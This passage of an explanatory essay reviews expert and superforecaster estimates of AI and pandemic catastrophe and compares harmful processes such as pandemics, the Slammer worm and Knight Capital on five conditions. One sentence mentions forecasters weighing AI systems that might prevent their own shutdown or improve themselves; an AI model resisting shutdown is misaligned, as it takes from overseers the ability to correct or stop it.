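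Forecasters also estimated the chance that, by 2100, a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Working from past pandemics, teams usually put the historical rate at 0.3–0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts, mostly because medicine has improved. COVID-19 gives that optimism some support, since its excess deaths in the first two years came to only about 0.2% of the world's population. But a deadlier virus that spread just as easily could have killed more than 1%.

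The AI row provides little information about simple software, because participants argued about systems that might prevent their own shutdown, improve themselves or build new weapons, nearly all of which would require planning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey from May and June 2026, asked about smaller disasters, which simple software might cause. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Software can cause harm through an error without planning anything, as Knight Capital's trading software did.

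The same survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So these experts also associate the largest harms with more capable systems.

### How far to trust the forecasts

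Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

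That mistake affects the risk estimates. Superforecasters in a follow-up survey raised their median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. But the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show which group to believe.

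The samples are another weakness. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on pathogens. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Wording can also change estimates greatly. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Specialists may be less affected by wording, but nobody has shown by how much.

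Definitions can also make forecasts look more alarming than they are. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. The most likely explanation is that the first study counts harms much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity as catastrophic.

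The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that general optimism or pessimism shifts all of a person's estimates together. It affects comparisons between risks much less. Both groups ranked AI above engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction, and engineered pathogens above natural ones.

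### Five conditions compared

Some mindless processes do much more harm than others, and neither incident counts nor forecasts explain why. Five conditions come up repeatedly in the cases already described: the process copies itself; people have given it authority, such as a trading account or control of a feed; it acts faster than people can respond; nobody who could stop it is keeping track of the harm; and someone profits from leaving it running or from the activity that spreads it.

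| Case | Copies itself | Has authority | Too fast | Harm not measured | Someone profits | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Tens of millions of deaths |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | 14.9 million excess deaths in two years |
| Resistant bacteria | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | 1.14 million deaths in 2021 |
| Amphibian fungus | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Perhaps 90 species extinct |
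| Slammer worm | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Brief disruption |
| Flash Crash | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly reversed within the hour |
| Knight Capital | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Over $460 million lost |
| German petrol pricing | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Up to 3.2 cents a litre |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unknown share of at least 10,000 deaths |

Some of these ratings are judgement calls. Facebook gets "partly" for copying because its users shared posts, and resistant bacteria get "partly" for profit because some people make money selling antibiotics that patients don't need.

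Copying is the only condition present in all three cases with more than a million deaths. Speed is present in two. None of the processes behind those deaths had any authority, which suggests that a process doesn't need authority if it can multiply. In the software cases, authority takes the place of copying. Knight's program didn't need to spread because it could already spend billions of dollars.

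Profit and unmeasured harm let damage continue, but they don't make it large at any one moment. The Black Death met only two of the conditions and did far more harm than the petrol-pricing software, which meets three, so counting conditions is a bad way to predict how much harm a process will do.

Slammer is the clearest exception to the pattern. It copied itself faster than any disease but did little lasting damage, because it destroyed nothing and people could restart and patch their machines. What a process damages, and whether people can restore it, may matter as much as any of the five conditions. Resistant bacteria are an exception on speed, since resistance has built up over decades and doctors could see it happening. Many people died in Myanmar, unlike in the other software cases, but there the software operated alongside an army that had planned the killing.

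The comparison suggests causes but can't prove them, because these cases were chosen for the harm they did. Most bacteria and introduced species copy themselves without doing recorded harm, and firms give authority to pricing and trading programs every day without disaster. A fair test would pick many processes without knowing how they turned out, rate them on the five conditions, and then count the harm.

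Better evidence comes from cases in which one condition changed while most others stayed the same. The comparison of German petrol markets with one adopter and those with two is an example. Smallpox is another, because vaccination stopped the virus from spreading without making it less deadly to people who caught it.
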